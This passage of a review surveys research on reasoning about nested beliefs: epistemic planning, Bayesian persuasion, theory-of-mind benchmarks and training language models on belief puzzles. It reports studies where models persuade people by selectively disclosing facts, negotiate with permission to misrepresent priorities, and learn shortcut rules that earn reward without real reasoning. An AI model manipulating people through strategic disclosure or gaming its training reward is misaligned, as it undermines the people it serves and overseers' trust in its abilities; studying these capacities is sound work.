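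Researchers then looked for restrictions that would make the plan existence problem decidable. Forbidding actions that change facts isn't enough. Limiting how deeply preconditions can nest knowledge isn't enough either, unless they can't mention knowledge at all. The last open case allowed a single level of knowledge in preconditions and no changes to facts. Achilleos (2026) proved in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that this case is undecidable too. Achilleos also showed that when there is only one person, the problem is decidable if she always knows what she doesn't know (axiom 5), but can be undecidable without that axiom.

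| Restriction on the actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Preconditions mention at most one level of knowledge, and facts never change | Undecidable |
| Preconditions mention only plain facts | Decidable, but the worst-case bound grows very fast with the depth of the goal |
| Preconditions mention only plain facts, and facts never change | PSPACE-complete |
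| Public announcements of plain facts only | NP-complete |

In the last two rows, the order of the actions doesn't matter, and repeating an action eventually has no further effect on the goal. For example, telling Priya twice in private has the same result as telling her once. The planner therefore only needs to find how many times to use each action, up to a known limit.

Dana's problem belongs to the undecidable class because Priya must believe that the present has arrived before she can collect it, but the problem is still easy. Undecidability means that no single program can answer every problem of this kind, though any particular one may be easy or hard.

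Another approach restricts the reasoning instead of the actions. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits how many levels of nested knowledge the planner can consider. The planner finds a plan whenever one exists within that limit, and raising the limit step by step eventually finds a plan if there is one. The worst-case computation rises steeply with the limit, but people seldom reason about each other beyond a few levels, so a low limit should usually be enough. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) instead adds to S5 the axiom that if Ann knows that Bob knows something, then Bob knows that Ann knows it. This makes planning decidable but excludes many ordinary situations, such as that of the waiter who spilled the gravy. He knew that his guest knew he was at fault, and he apologized because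 she might not know that he knew.

### Persuading a judge

Dana could count on Priya to believe her and to want the same thing. Speakers often face listeners whose aims differ from theirs, and they usually want to influence the listener's decision. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this problem in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty.

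A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor can't lie, but she chooses what kind of investigation to carry out before she knows the result. The judge knows what she chose and sees the result. If she investigates nothing, the probability stays at 0.3 and the judge acquits everybody. If her investigation always reveals the truth, he convicts the 30 who are guilty.

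She can do better with a less accurate investigation, which gives an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, chosen at random. A defendant with an incriminating result is then guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so he convicts 60 of the 100 defendants. No investigation can lead to more convictions, because at least half of the convicted defendants must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

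The judge knows how the investigation works and draws the right conclusion from it, so he isn't deceived. But he gains nothing from it, because he now convicts 30 innocent people, and acquitting everyone would also have been wrong in 30 cases.

Suppose the judge requires a probability of 0.6, but the prosecutor doesn't know this. Her investigation still produces 60 incriminating results, each of which makes guilt 50% likely, so he acquits all 60 defendants instead of convicting them. The same thing happens if his threshold is 0.5 but he privately thinks only a quarter of defendants are guilty, because an incriminating result then raises his probability of guilt to only about 0.44.

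If she had known that the threshold was 0.6, she could have reduced the number of innocent defendants with incriminating results to 20. The probability of guilt given such a result would then be 30/50 = 0.6, and he would convict 50. In general, for a known threshold *t* of at least 0.3, she can get at most 30/*t* convictions. The cautious investigation also works on a judge with a threshold of 0.5, though it yields 10 fewer convictions than the best investigation for that judge. If she is unsure which of the two judges she faces, she should therefore use the cautious one unless she is more than five-sixths sure that the threshold is 0.5.

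If she considers every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely, her choice of investigation doesn't affect how many convictions she can expect. A result that makes guilt 50% likely then has a 50% chance of satisfying the judge, and one that makes it 80% likely has an 80% chance. Since the probabilities of guilt must average 0.3 over all defendants, she can always expect 30 convictions.

Her whole advantage comes from what she knows about this particular judge. She can use probability theory to work out how to use his threshold, but she has to learn the threshold itself from his past decisions or from people who know him. She also needs to know that he will update correctly, which many people in the dirty faces experiments failed to do.

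### Language models that choose what to disclose

A language model faces a similar problem when it has to persuade someone by choosing which facts to mention. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames, which is unrelated to the logic puzzles of the same name. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the listener is missing four.

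The persuader can't make false statements. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the listener dislikes fast development and currently prefers C. If the persuader mentions only that A would slow development and that C would speed it up, the listener switches to A. But if the persuader also mentions everything good about B, the listener chooses B. In every game, disclosing two particular facts leads the listener to the persuader's choice, while disclosing everything leads to a third proposal.

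The listener was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions about those facts and values but never volunteered anything. In half the games the persuader could see this information from the start, and in the other half the persuader had to ask for it. A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time.

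When the information was hidden, the 124 human participants won 29% of their games. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 11 percentage points lower, which wasn't reliably better than chance. When the information was visible, the model won 78% and the humans 22%. The model struggled with hidden information because it seldom asked questions. In its first message it disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for humans.

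Moore and his colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds which the language models lack. Their own follow-up tests make this less certain. When o1-preview had to choose explicitly on each turn between disclosing something and asking something, it won 80% of 20 games with hidden information. It could evidently use the answers once something prompted it to ask. However, a written hint that it might want to ask about preferences didn't help, which fits their conclusion.

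In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the same group repeated the test with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and then replaced the program with human listeners. In the second experiment, the listeners played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, listeners kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Participants learned afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or a model.

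| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | o3 succeeds | Human persuaders succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

When persuading people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its leads in the two hidden conditions could be due to chance. It still asked only 0.4 questions per game in the role-play games with hidden information, while disclosing 4.4 facts. The researchers also calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, so something other than well-chosen facts must have moved the human listeners.

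Rhetoric may have played a role, but part of the explanation is more benign. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas people could do the persuader a favour. People also volunteered what they wanted. They almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. Much of what counted as persuasion in the experiment therefore benefited the listener.

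The jump from 43% to 94% in the third experiment seems to illustrate the prosecutor's lesson again, since o3 did far better once it could see the listener's survey answers. However, the two figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. The exclusions also show that even asking people directly what they value was a poor guide to what they would choose. In 224 of the 370 completed games, the listener's first choice, made before any persuasion, wasn't the one their survey answers implied.

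These experiments show that a low score with the program is no evidence that a model can't influence people. Because o3 is well over a year old, the results don't show what current models can do.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured more directly what models learn about the other side. They had language models from two families negotiate 160 deals over five issues, each with a private table of how many points every outcome was worth. When asked afterwards, the models correctly named their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. This minimum has the same role as the judge's threshold, and misjudging that threshold by 0.1 lost the prosecutor every conviction.

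The models also tended to attribute their own priorities to their partners. Li and colleagues gave a finished transcript to a model that hadn't taken part, along with a points table of its own. From the same transcript, it identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own table matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when its priorities were reversed. In half the negotiations, the models were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, but this made little difference to the outcome. Those deals wasted 21.6% of the available value, compared with 19.5% when the instructions required honesty.

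## Testing whether a language model can reason about nested beliefs

When o3 persuaded people in the experiments above, it seldom asked what they knew or wanted, so its success says little about how well it reasons about beliefs. Testing that ability takes questions that have a definite answer and are hard to get right in any other way. The strengths and flaws of recent tests suggest the following procedure:

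1. Start from a formal model and generate the story and the questions from it, so that a program can compute the right answers.
2. Vary the story and the logic separately. Tell the same puzzle as several different stories, and combine each story with easier and harder logic.
3. Block shallow routes to the answer. Someone who ignores one of the beliefs in the question, or who simply says where things really are, should get it wrong.
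4. Test use as well as recognition. Ask what people will do, and give the model tasks in which it has to act on what others know.
5. Report which model took the test and whether it could reason before it answered.

### Puzzles with computed answers

Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould followed the first of these steps in 2023 with *MindGames*. Each puzzle has a few people, one yes-or-no fact about each person, a table of who can observe which facts, and a series of public announcements. The language model has to classify a statement such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy" as true or false. A program called a model checker computes the right answer from the possible worlds.

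The puzzles have four settings, which differ in what people can observe at the start. The first is the muddy children puzzle, and the second adds a mirror in which people can see their own foreheads. In the third, the fact is whether someone is thirsty, and people know only about themselves. In the fourth, everyone draws a card, and a random selection of people see each card.

Sileo and Lernould also looked for examples that a model could get right from the wording alone. They trained a small language model on 11,200 examples, and it got 83% of new examples right. They assumed that the examples it answered correctly and confidently contained cues that gave away the answer, and published its confidence levels so that others could leave those examples out.

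GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, did not consistently do better than guessing, and larger versions had no clear advantage over smaller ones. GPT-4 got 14 out of 20 items right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. In one puzzle, Robert heard an announcement that not everyone's forehead was muddy, but GPT-4 wrongly concluded that he couldn't know whether everyone's was. Two language researchers who tried the test averaged 94%, and most of their mistakes came from confusing "knows that" with "knows whether".

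These results are now mainly of historical interest. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave similar puzzles to newer models and varied the story and the logic separately. Three of their seven stories are classics that probably appear many times in the models' training data: the muddy children, wise men with coloured hats, and islanders who don't know the colour of their own eyes. The researchers invented the other four, about a safety inspection, a health screening, a singing contest and an Olympic qualifying round. For each story they generated 100 puzzles in which everyone sees everyone else and 100 in which each person sees a random selection of the others, 1,400 in total.

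Every puzzle has ten people, and the model plays one of them. In one example about the Olympics, a coach tells each gymnast which of the others reached the final, and announces that at least one gymnast did. In round one, the finalists say they know their own result, and the rest say they don't. In round two, you must say whether you reached the final, and the coach has told you of only one finalist. You didn't reach it, because otherwise the coach would have told her about you, and she couldn't have been sure of her own result in round one.

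The question is always about the first round in which the person can work out the answer, because in later rounds the model could copy it from the answers already listed in the prompt.

If everyone sees everyone else, the rule for the muddy children gives the solution, except that everything happens *q* − 1 rounds earlier when the announcement says that at least *q* people have the property. No such rule exists for partial views, because the reasoning then depends on who sees whom. For example, the father says that at least two of Amy, Ben and Cath are muddy. Amy sees only Ben, Ben sees only Cath, Cath sees only Amy, and all three know this. Only Amy and Ben are muddy. Ben sees that Cath is clean, so he steps forward at once. Amy can't see Cath, but she knows that Ben could be sure he was muddy only if Cath was clean. She concludes that Cath is clean and that she herself is muddy.

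In the puzzles with partial views, the announcement is always that at least eight of the ten people have the property. This leaves only 56 possible worlds, which a program can check almost instantly. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to puzzles whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

| Model | Full views, classic stories | Full views, new stories | Partial views, classic stories | Partial views, new stories |
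|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The new stories made almost no difference with full views, so the models weren't just repeating answers to puzzles they had seen before. Gabay and colleagues think the models recognise the type of puzzle and apply its standard solution, which doesn't work for partial views. But the scores would also fall if the models reasoned from the possible worlds and made more mistakes in longer calculations, and the researchers agree that partial views are inherently harder. GPT-5's results support their explanation, because with partial views it did worse on the classic stories, as if these had prompted it to use the wrong method, but GPT-5-nano did worse on the new ones. GPT-5-nano's score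 of 0.08 probably means it mostly answered "I don't know", which is never correct in these puzzles.

The researchers left out five other models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because they scored between 46% and 52% on the muddy children with full views. The test format may be partly responsible for these low scores. The prompt asked for the answer on the first line, followed by an explanation, and the researchers graded only the first line. The four models in the table reason before they answer, but a model that isn't set to do so has to answer before working anything out. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 scored no higher than OLMo 3 7B, a far smaller model.

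### Questions that sound deeper than they are

Counting the beliefs in a question can overstate how much reasoning it takes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as the cake went into the fridge, the answer is the fridge, and one can ignore three of the names.

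Now suppose they leave one at a time. All four see the cake on the table, and Dan leaves. The others see it go into the fridge, and Carol leaves. Amy and Ben see it go into the oven, and Ben leaves. Then Amy moves it to the cupboard. Amy thinks that it is in the cupboard, that Ben thinks it is in the oven, that Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge, and that Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is on the table.

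You et al. define a question's effective order as the number of different events that settle these successive beliefs, counting only the latest relevant event for each belief. It is one when everybody watched together and four when they left one at a time. In the Sally–Anne story, the question "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" has effective order two, because Anne's own belief comes from moving the marble and her belief about Sally's belief comes from seeing Sally put it in the basket. If we swap the names, the effective order is one, because both beliefs come from Sally putting the marble in the basket.

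Even a question with full effective order can have a shortcut. In the story where people leave one at a time, a model can get the right answer by working out only where Dan thinks the cake is, or where Amy thinks he thinks it is. The writer could block both shortcuts by having Dan look through the window at the end while Amy notices him. Dan then thinks the cake is in the cupboard, and Amy knows he does. But she has no reason to think that Ben or Carol knows Dan looked, so the answer to the full question is still the table.

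You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the deepest questions in three published benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Deepest questions | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 second-order questions | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 second-order questions | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 fourth-order questions | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions require fourth-order reasoning. The most common reason the others don't is that two people in the chain saw the same decisive event. In other cases, nothing relevant happened while someone was absent, or one person's view of another's belief is given explicitly in the story. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

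Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, had models reconstruct the story as the first person in the chain would have seen it, then as that person thinks the next one saw it, and so on. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% on Hi-ToM, but the benchmark's three deep questions are too few to show that the method handles fourth-order beliefs. The answer key is also unreliable. Hi-ToM contains two copies of each of its 600 questions, and for 138 of them the copies have different answers marked as correct. When You and colleagues tried the method with four other models on questions with full effective order, it averaged 45.0% at fourth order.

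### Results on questions with full depth

Those questions come from HOPTOM, a benchmark that You and colleagues built to avoid such shortcuts. They decided who would see what before writing each story. The benchmark has 100 stories, each told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each version has five questions of full effective order, from first to fifth, and four control questions that contain as many beliefs but can be answered with a shortcut. The models answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list.

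You and colleagues tested four models in September 2026. In the table, "direct" means the model answered without extended thinking or a request to reason, and "step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning first. The last two columns cover only the narratives.

| Model | First order, direct | Fourth order, direct | Fourth order, step by step | Fourth order, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
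| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% | 49% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 17.0% | 43% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 14.5% | 23% | 70% |
| Average | 73.5% | 20.0% | 39.3% | 70.3% |

In a separate test, the four models did much better when they could think at length before answering, averaging 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The fall to 20.0% therefore describes models that answer without this extra thinking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have stronger models now, so the best current ones would probably score above 60.5% at fourth order.

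The solver splits the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and lists the events, noting who saw each one and who knew that those people had seen it. For each belief in the question, the program looks up the latest event that determines it. With both the solver and extended thinking, the average was 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth.

Almost all of the solver's errors seem to come from the lists the models wrote. The program got every answer right on 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct lists, compared with 73.1% when it used the models' lists. The stronger models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did nearly as well when they applied the rules themselves instead of leaving that to the program, while the other two got much worse. Most of the difficulty is in the translation, as in Bolander's work on the Sally–Anne story.

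A further experiment suggests where direct answers go wrong. At fourth order, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B, both open models, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. When You and colleagues blocked the models' access to single paragraphs of the story, hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question usually had the largest effect on these errors, and hiding the one that settles the full question had almost none.

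People found the questions hard too. Twenty participants from a Chinese online panel answered questions on three of the stories and got 58.3% right at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They got 41.7% on the fourth-order control questions, where shortcuts were possible. They couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the text in their input, so the comparison doesn't show that the models reason better. The higher score at third order than at second also suggests that, with only three stories, the scores depend on details other than the depth of nesting.

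The answer format can matter more than the depth of the question. When You and colleagues replaced open answers with a choice of seven, Claude Opus 5.5's score without extended thinking rose from 34.0% to 92.4% on the same 900 questions. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The researchers prefer open answers because options provide cues and let models eliminate wrong answers. But only Claude's score jumped, so it is unclear whether the options revealed the answers or the open format had understated Claude's ability.

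### Whether more reasoning helps

The gains from extended thinking seem to contradict the findings of *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026). In that study, models trained to reason at length did not consistently beat ordinary ones on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, gave wrong answers that were mostly very long, typically around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that too much deliberation harms this kind of reasoning.

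A simpler explanation may be that some of the long responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. Wherever the settings allowed it, the researchers limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces one by one. In English this is roughly 8,000 characters. The limit could also explain why Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Some researchers do think that reasoning helps, as the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) indicates.

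### Predicting what people will do

A model might work out that Ruth hasn't heard about the failed test and still predict that she will reject the code change. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test for this kind of mistake. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

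- Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see inside a closed can. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators accepted in every respect.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. In the 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on what people know, 64.4% on what they will do and 40.0% on whether their behaviour was reasonable. Several models did far worse than guessing on the last question, which suggests that they treated Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-4o made this mistake with a story in which Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox where she has hidden a venomous snake. It predicted that the neighbour would keep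 away and call animal control, and reasoned step by step about the danger of a snake that the neighbour had no way of knowing about.

Reminding a model of its earlier answer helps a lot. Gu and colleagues put the question about what Mary knows, and the model's answer to it, into the prompt before asking what she would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. Asking it to think step by step raised these scores only to 77.2% and 39.4%. The model's earlier answer already contained much of what it needed, but the model hadn't used it. For GPT-4o, however, the reminder raised the judgment score only to 42.2%.

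Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even wider gap in a small model. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what people knew in 99.4% of the stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. Its overall score of 51.5% obscures this difference, so they recommend reporting the scores separately. A reminder raised the prediction score to 63.2%, and brief extra training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that gets better at using beliefs for one task may therefore not get better at using them for another.

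Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models. It is also unclear how much can be learned about a model's ability by giving it a reminder. Doing so shows that the model can use the belief once something draws attention to it, but in ordinary use there may be no reminder.

### Acting on what others know

In these stories the model is only an onlooker. *Position* (2024), which calls the existing benchmarks broken, distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting others, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. In its experiments, language models played simple games with very simple partners. Some models predicted their partners well but adapted to them badly, and others did the reverse.

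At Google, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a test of use that fits into a single prompt. Two copies of a model each get a profession, say a tailor and a surgeon, and both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win if they choose the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
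- If only the tailor knows who the partner is, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows anything about the other, they should choose "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, scored only 20% to 30% when one player knew more than the other. The most common mistake was that the better-informed player didn't account for what the partner didn't know. The scores count only matches on the word that the researchers expected, so two players who both chose "fabric" would fail the test even though they had won the game. The argument for "bicycle" is also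 the weakest of the three, since a player who knows nothing about the partner has little reason to expect the same choice. Rocca and colleagues used only ten sets of words and call their work a pilot study.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test, with 300 tasks set in a simulated house. Two or more agents, usually three, have to put objects in certain places or open and close things. Each agent has private information, can't enter every room, and can send only a few messages. A task might require one agent to tell another which cabinet to use before the second puts something in the wrong one. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when they all had all the information, so failures shouldn't come from difficulty moving around the house. After each attempt, the agents also answered questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge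 is in.

The benchmark has a standard half and a hard half. On the hard half, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks and answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Gemini Pro, which did best on the belief questions, answered 63.3% of them correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to problems with who knew what. For example, agents passed on a crucial fact too late, or sent their few messages to someone who couldn't use the information.

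There are several reasons to be cautious about the result of zero. The program that generated the hard tasks worked from examples, 90% of which current models had failed. Three of the seven models had incomplete runs, and the researchers counted the missing attempts as failures. The percentages are all consistent with about 40 tasks in each half, which is a small sample for such a striking result.

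On the standard half, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, the gap reversed for some models. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini Pro had a similar pattern. A test made up only of belief questions can therefore also underestimate how well a model acts on beliefs.

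## Testing whether training on formal puzzles carries over to people

If a developer trains a language model on puzzles like the muddy children, the model will get better at those puzzles. For the question about overseers, what matters is how far the improvement spreads. One can order the possible tests by their distance from the training:

1. New stories with the same logic. A model trained on muddy children solves the puzzle about the gymnasts and their coach.
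2. New logic. A model trained on questions up to third order answers fourth-order ones.
3. Ordinary belief stories. The model works out where Sally will look for her marble.
4. Real people. The model predicts whether Ruth will approve the code change.

Researchers have often found improvement on the nearest tests. They disagree about ordinary belief stories, and their training studies stop short of real people.

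### Training on belief puzzles

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each correct answer earned 1 point, and presenting the reasoning and answer in the required format earned 0.1. The questions came from three datasets. Hi-ToM contains stories that a program builds from templates, ExploreToM contains stories that a program designs to be hard for language models, and FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets, then tested all seven on a fourth, OpenToM, whose stories were inspired by the Sally–Anne task.

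The model trained on Hi-ToM was given only questions up to third order. The scores before training are for the same model when prompted to reason step by step.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, first order | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Hi-ToM, second order | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Hi-ToM, third order | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Hi-ToM, fourth order (not trained) | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| OpenToM (not trained) | 59.2% | 59.9% |

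The improvement carried over to a new order of belief but not to a new dataset. None of the other six models did much better on OpenToM, where scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%.

The fourth-order score is suspicious because it is the highest. Before training, the model did worse on deep questions than on shallow ones, as people do, but afterwards it did better on the deep ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone raised the fourth-order score to 85.8% and lowered the first-order score to 35.0%, even though anyone who can work out what four people think about each other should be able to work out what one person thinks. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned patterns in the templates.

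Training on FANToM gave a similar result. The model's score on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. Its score fell slightly, to 40.9%, when it had to list the people who knew a fact or could answer a question about it, even though the conversations were of the same kind.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A year later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. Their own model, trained on Hi-ToM, also did better on deep questions than on shallow ones, so they checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a sample of questions with the answers and asked it to suggest simple rules for getting them right. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common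 answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked separately for wordings that gave the answer away.

Four of the eight datasets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training:

- In Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always the object's location when "the outermost agent leaves the scene". This rule gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% at third and fourth order.
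- In ExploreToM, questions that ask for a room usually have the only room in the story as their answer. For the rest, one can name the container mentioned last. Together these two rules get 87% right.
- In FANToM, one can answer "yes" to any question about whether somebody knows something if that person's name appears in a short extract from the conversation. This gets 85% of such questions right.

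None of these rules requires working out what one person thinks another believes. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model that learns such a rule earns the same reward as one that reasons through every belief, and the rule is easier to apply. This would explain Sarangi and Salam's strangest result, since the Hi-ToM rule works best on the deepest questions. It would also explain the flat scores on OpenToM, because a rule about who left when is little help with questions such as whether a container has become fuller or easier to reach. The explanation also fits a finding by You and colleagues that very few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have an effective order of four.

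Zhong and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on flawed and on clean data. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (flawed) | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| OpenToM (clean) | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenToM (clean) | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
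| First-order OpenToM questions | Second-order OpenToM questions | 45.7% | 74.3% |
| First-order ToMATO questions | Second-order ToMATO questions | 62.2% | 84.8% |

ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about what the speakers believe, know, want, intend and feel. Training on the clean data produced gains, while training on the flawed data produced a loss, so Sarangi and Salam's negative result may be due more to their datasets than to limits on what a small model can learn.

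The case is weaker than it looks, though. The largest gain on a new dataset was nine points on ExploreToM, which had failed the check for shortcuts. On ToMATO, which passed, the gain was only 2.9 points. The loss in the first row is also hard to interpret, since a low score on Hi-ToM could mean the model was applying the wrong shortcut. The two studies also differ in more than their data. Zhong and colleagues trained on about three times as many OpenToM questions as Sarangi and Salam took from each dataset, and used a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more. Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier experiment with only the data changed.

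The large gains on second-order questions after training on first-order ones are better evidence, because the check found no shortcuts in either dataset. They show that a small model can learn something about one level of belief that helps with two levels. But the clean datasets stop at second order, so they can't show whether this continues at higher orders.

The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to give the right answer without reasoning, lowered the score on ToMATO from 67.5% to 56.8%. Zhong and colleagues also rewrote stories so that the correct answer changed, for example by replacing "likes" with "dislikes". On OpenToM, this lowered the score from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model that reasoned and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the one that did not.

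All of this training used belief stories, and the tests used other belief stories. If a developer trained a model on epistemic logic instead, the training material would be less similar to the tests.

### A checker trained on computed beliefs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, came closer to that case by using dynamic epistemic logic to produce training data. They didn't retrain the model that answers the questions. They trained a second model to check its reasoning:

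1. A program generated 20,000 questions about stories like those in Hi-ToM.
2. A second program applied the product update to each story, sentence by sentence, and computed the nested belief after each one.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote its own step-by-step solutions, some of them wrong.
4. Wu and colleagues marked each step as right or wrong by comparing it with the computed belief, and trained the checker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict these marks.

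At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 solutions to the same question. The checker scores each solution, and the program adds up the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 47.4% to 81.0% on Hi-ToM. Choosing the most common answer didn't help, however many solutions the model wrote, so the improvement must come from the checker.

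Hi-ToM has the flaws described above, and the checker had trained on stories of the same type. A better test is a set of false-belief tasks that people wrote, with control stories in which nobody is mistaken.

| Model that answers | All tasks, alone | All tasks, with checker | False-belief tasks, alone | False-belief tasks, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 88.8% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
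| Qwen3-4B | 84.4% | 89.4% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 40.6% | 18.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.0% | 27.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

The checker improved every model's results on average, though it didn't help the smallest model with false-belief tasks. Something it learned from computed labels on template stories therefore carried over to ordinary stories. The gains were modest for models that could already do the tasks. The smallest models scored around 20%, which may mean that they often failed to give a usable answer. If so, the checker helped partly by picking out well-formed solutions. Wu and colleagues also used the best of four ways of combining the step scores, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

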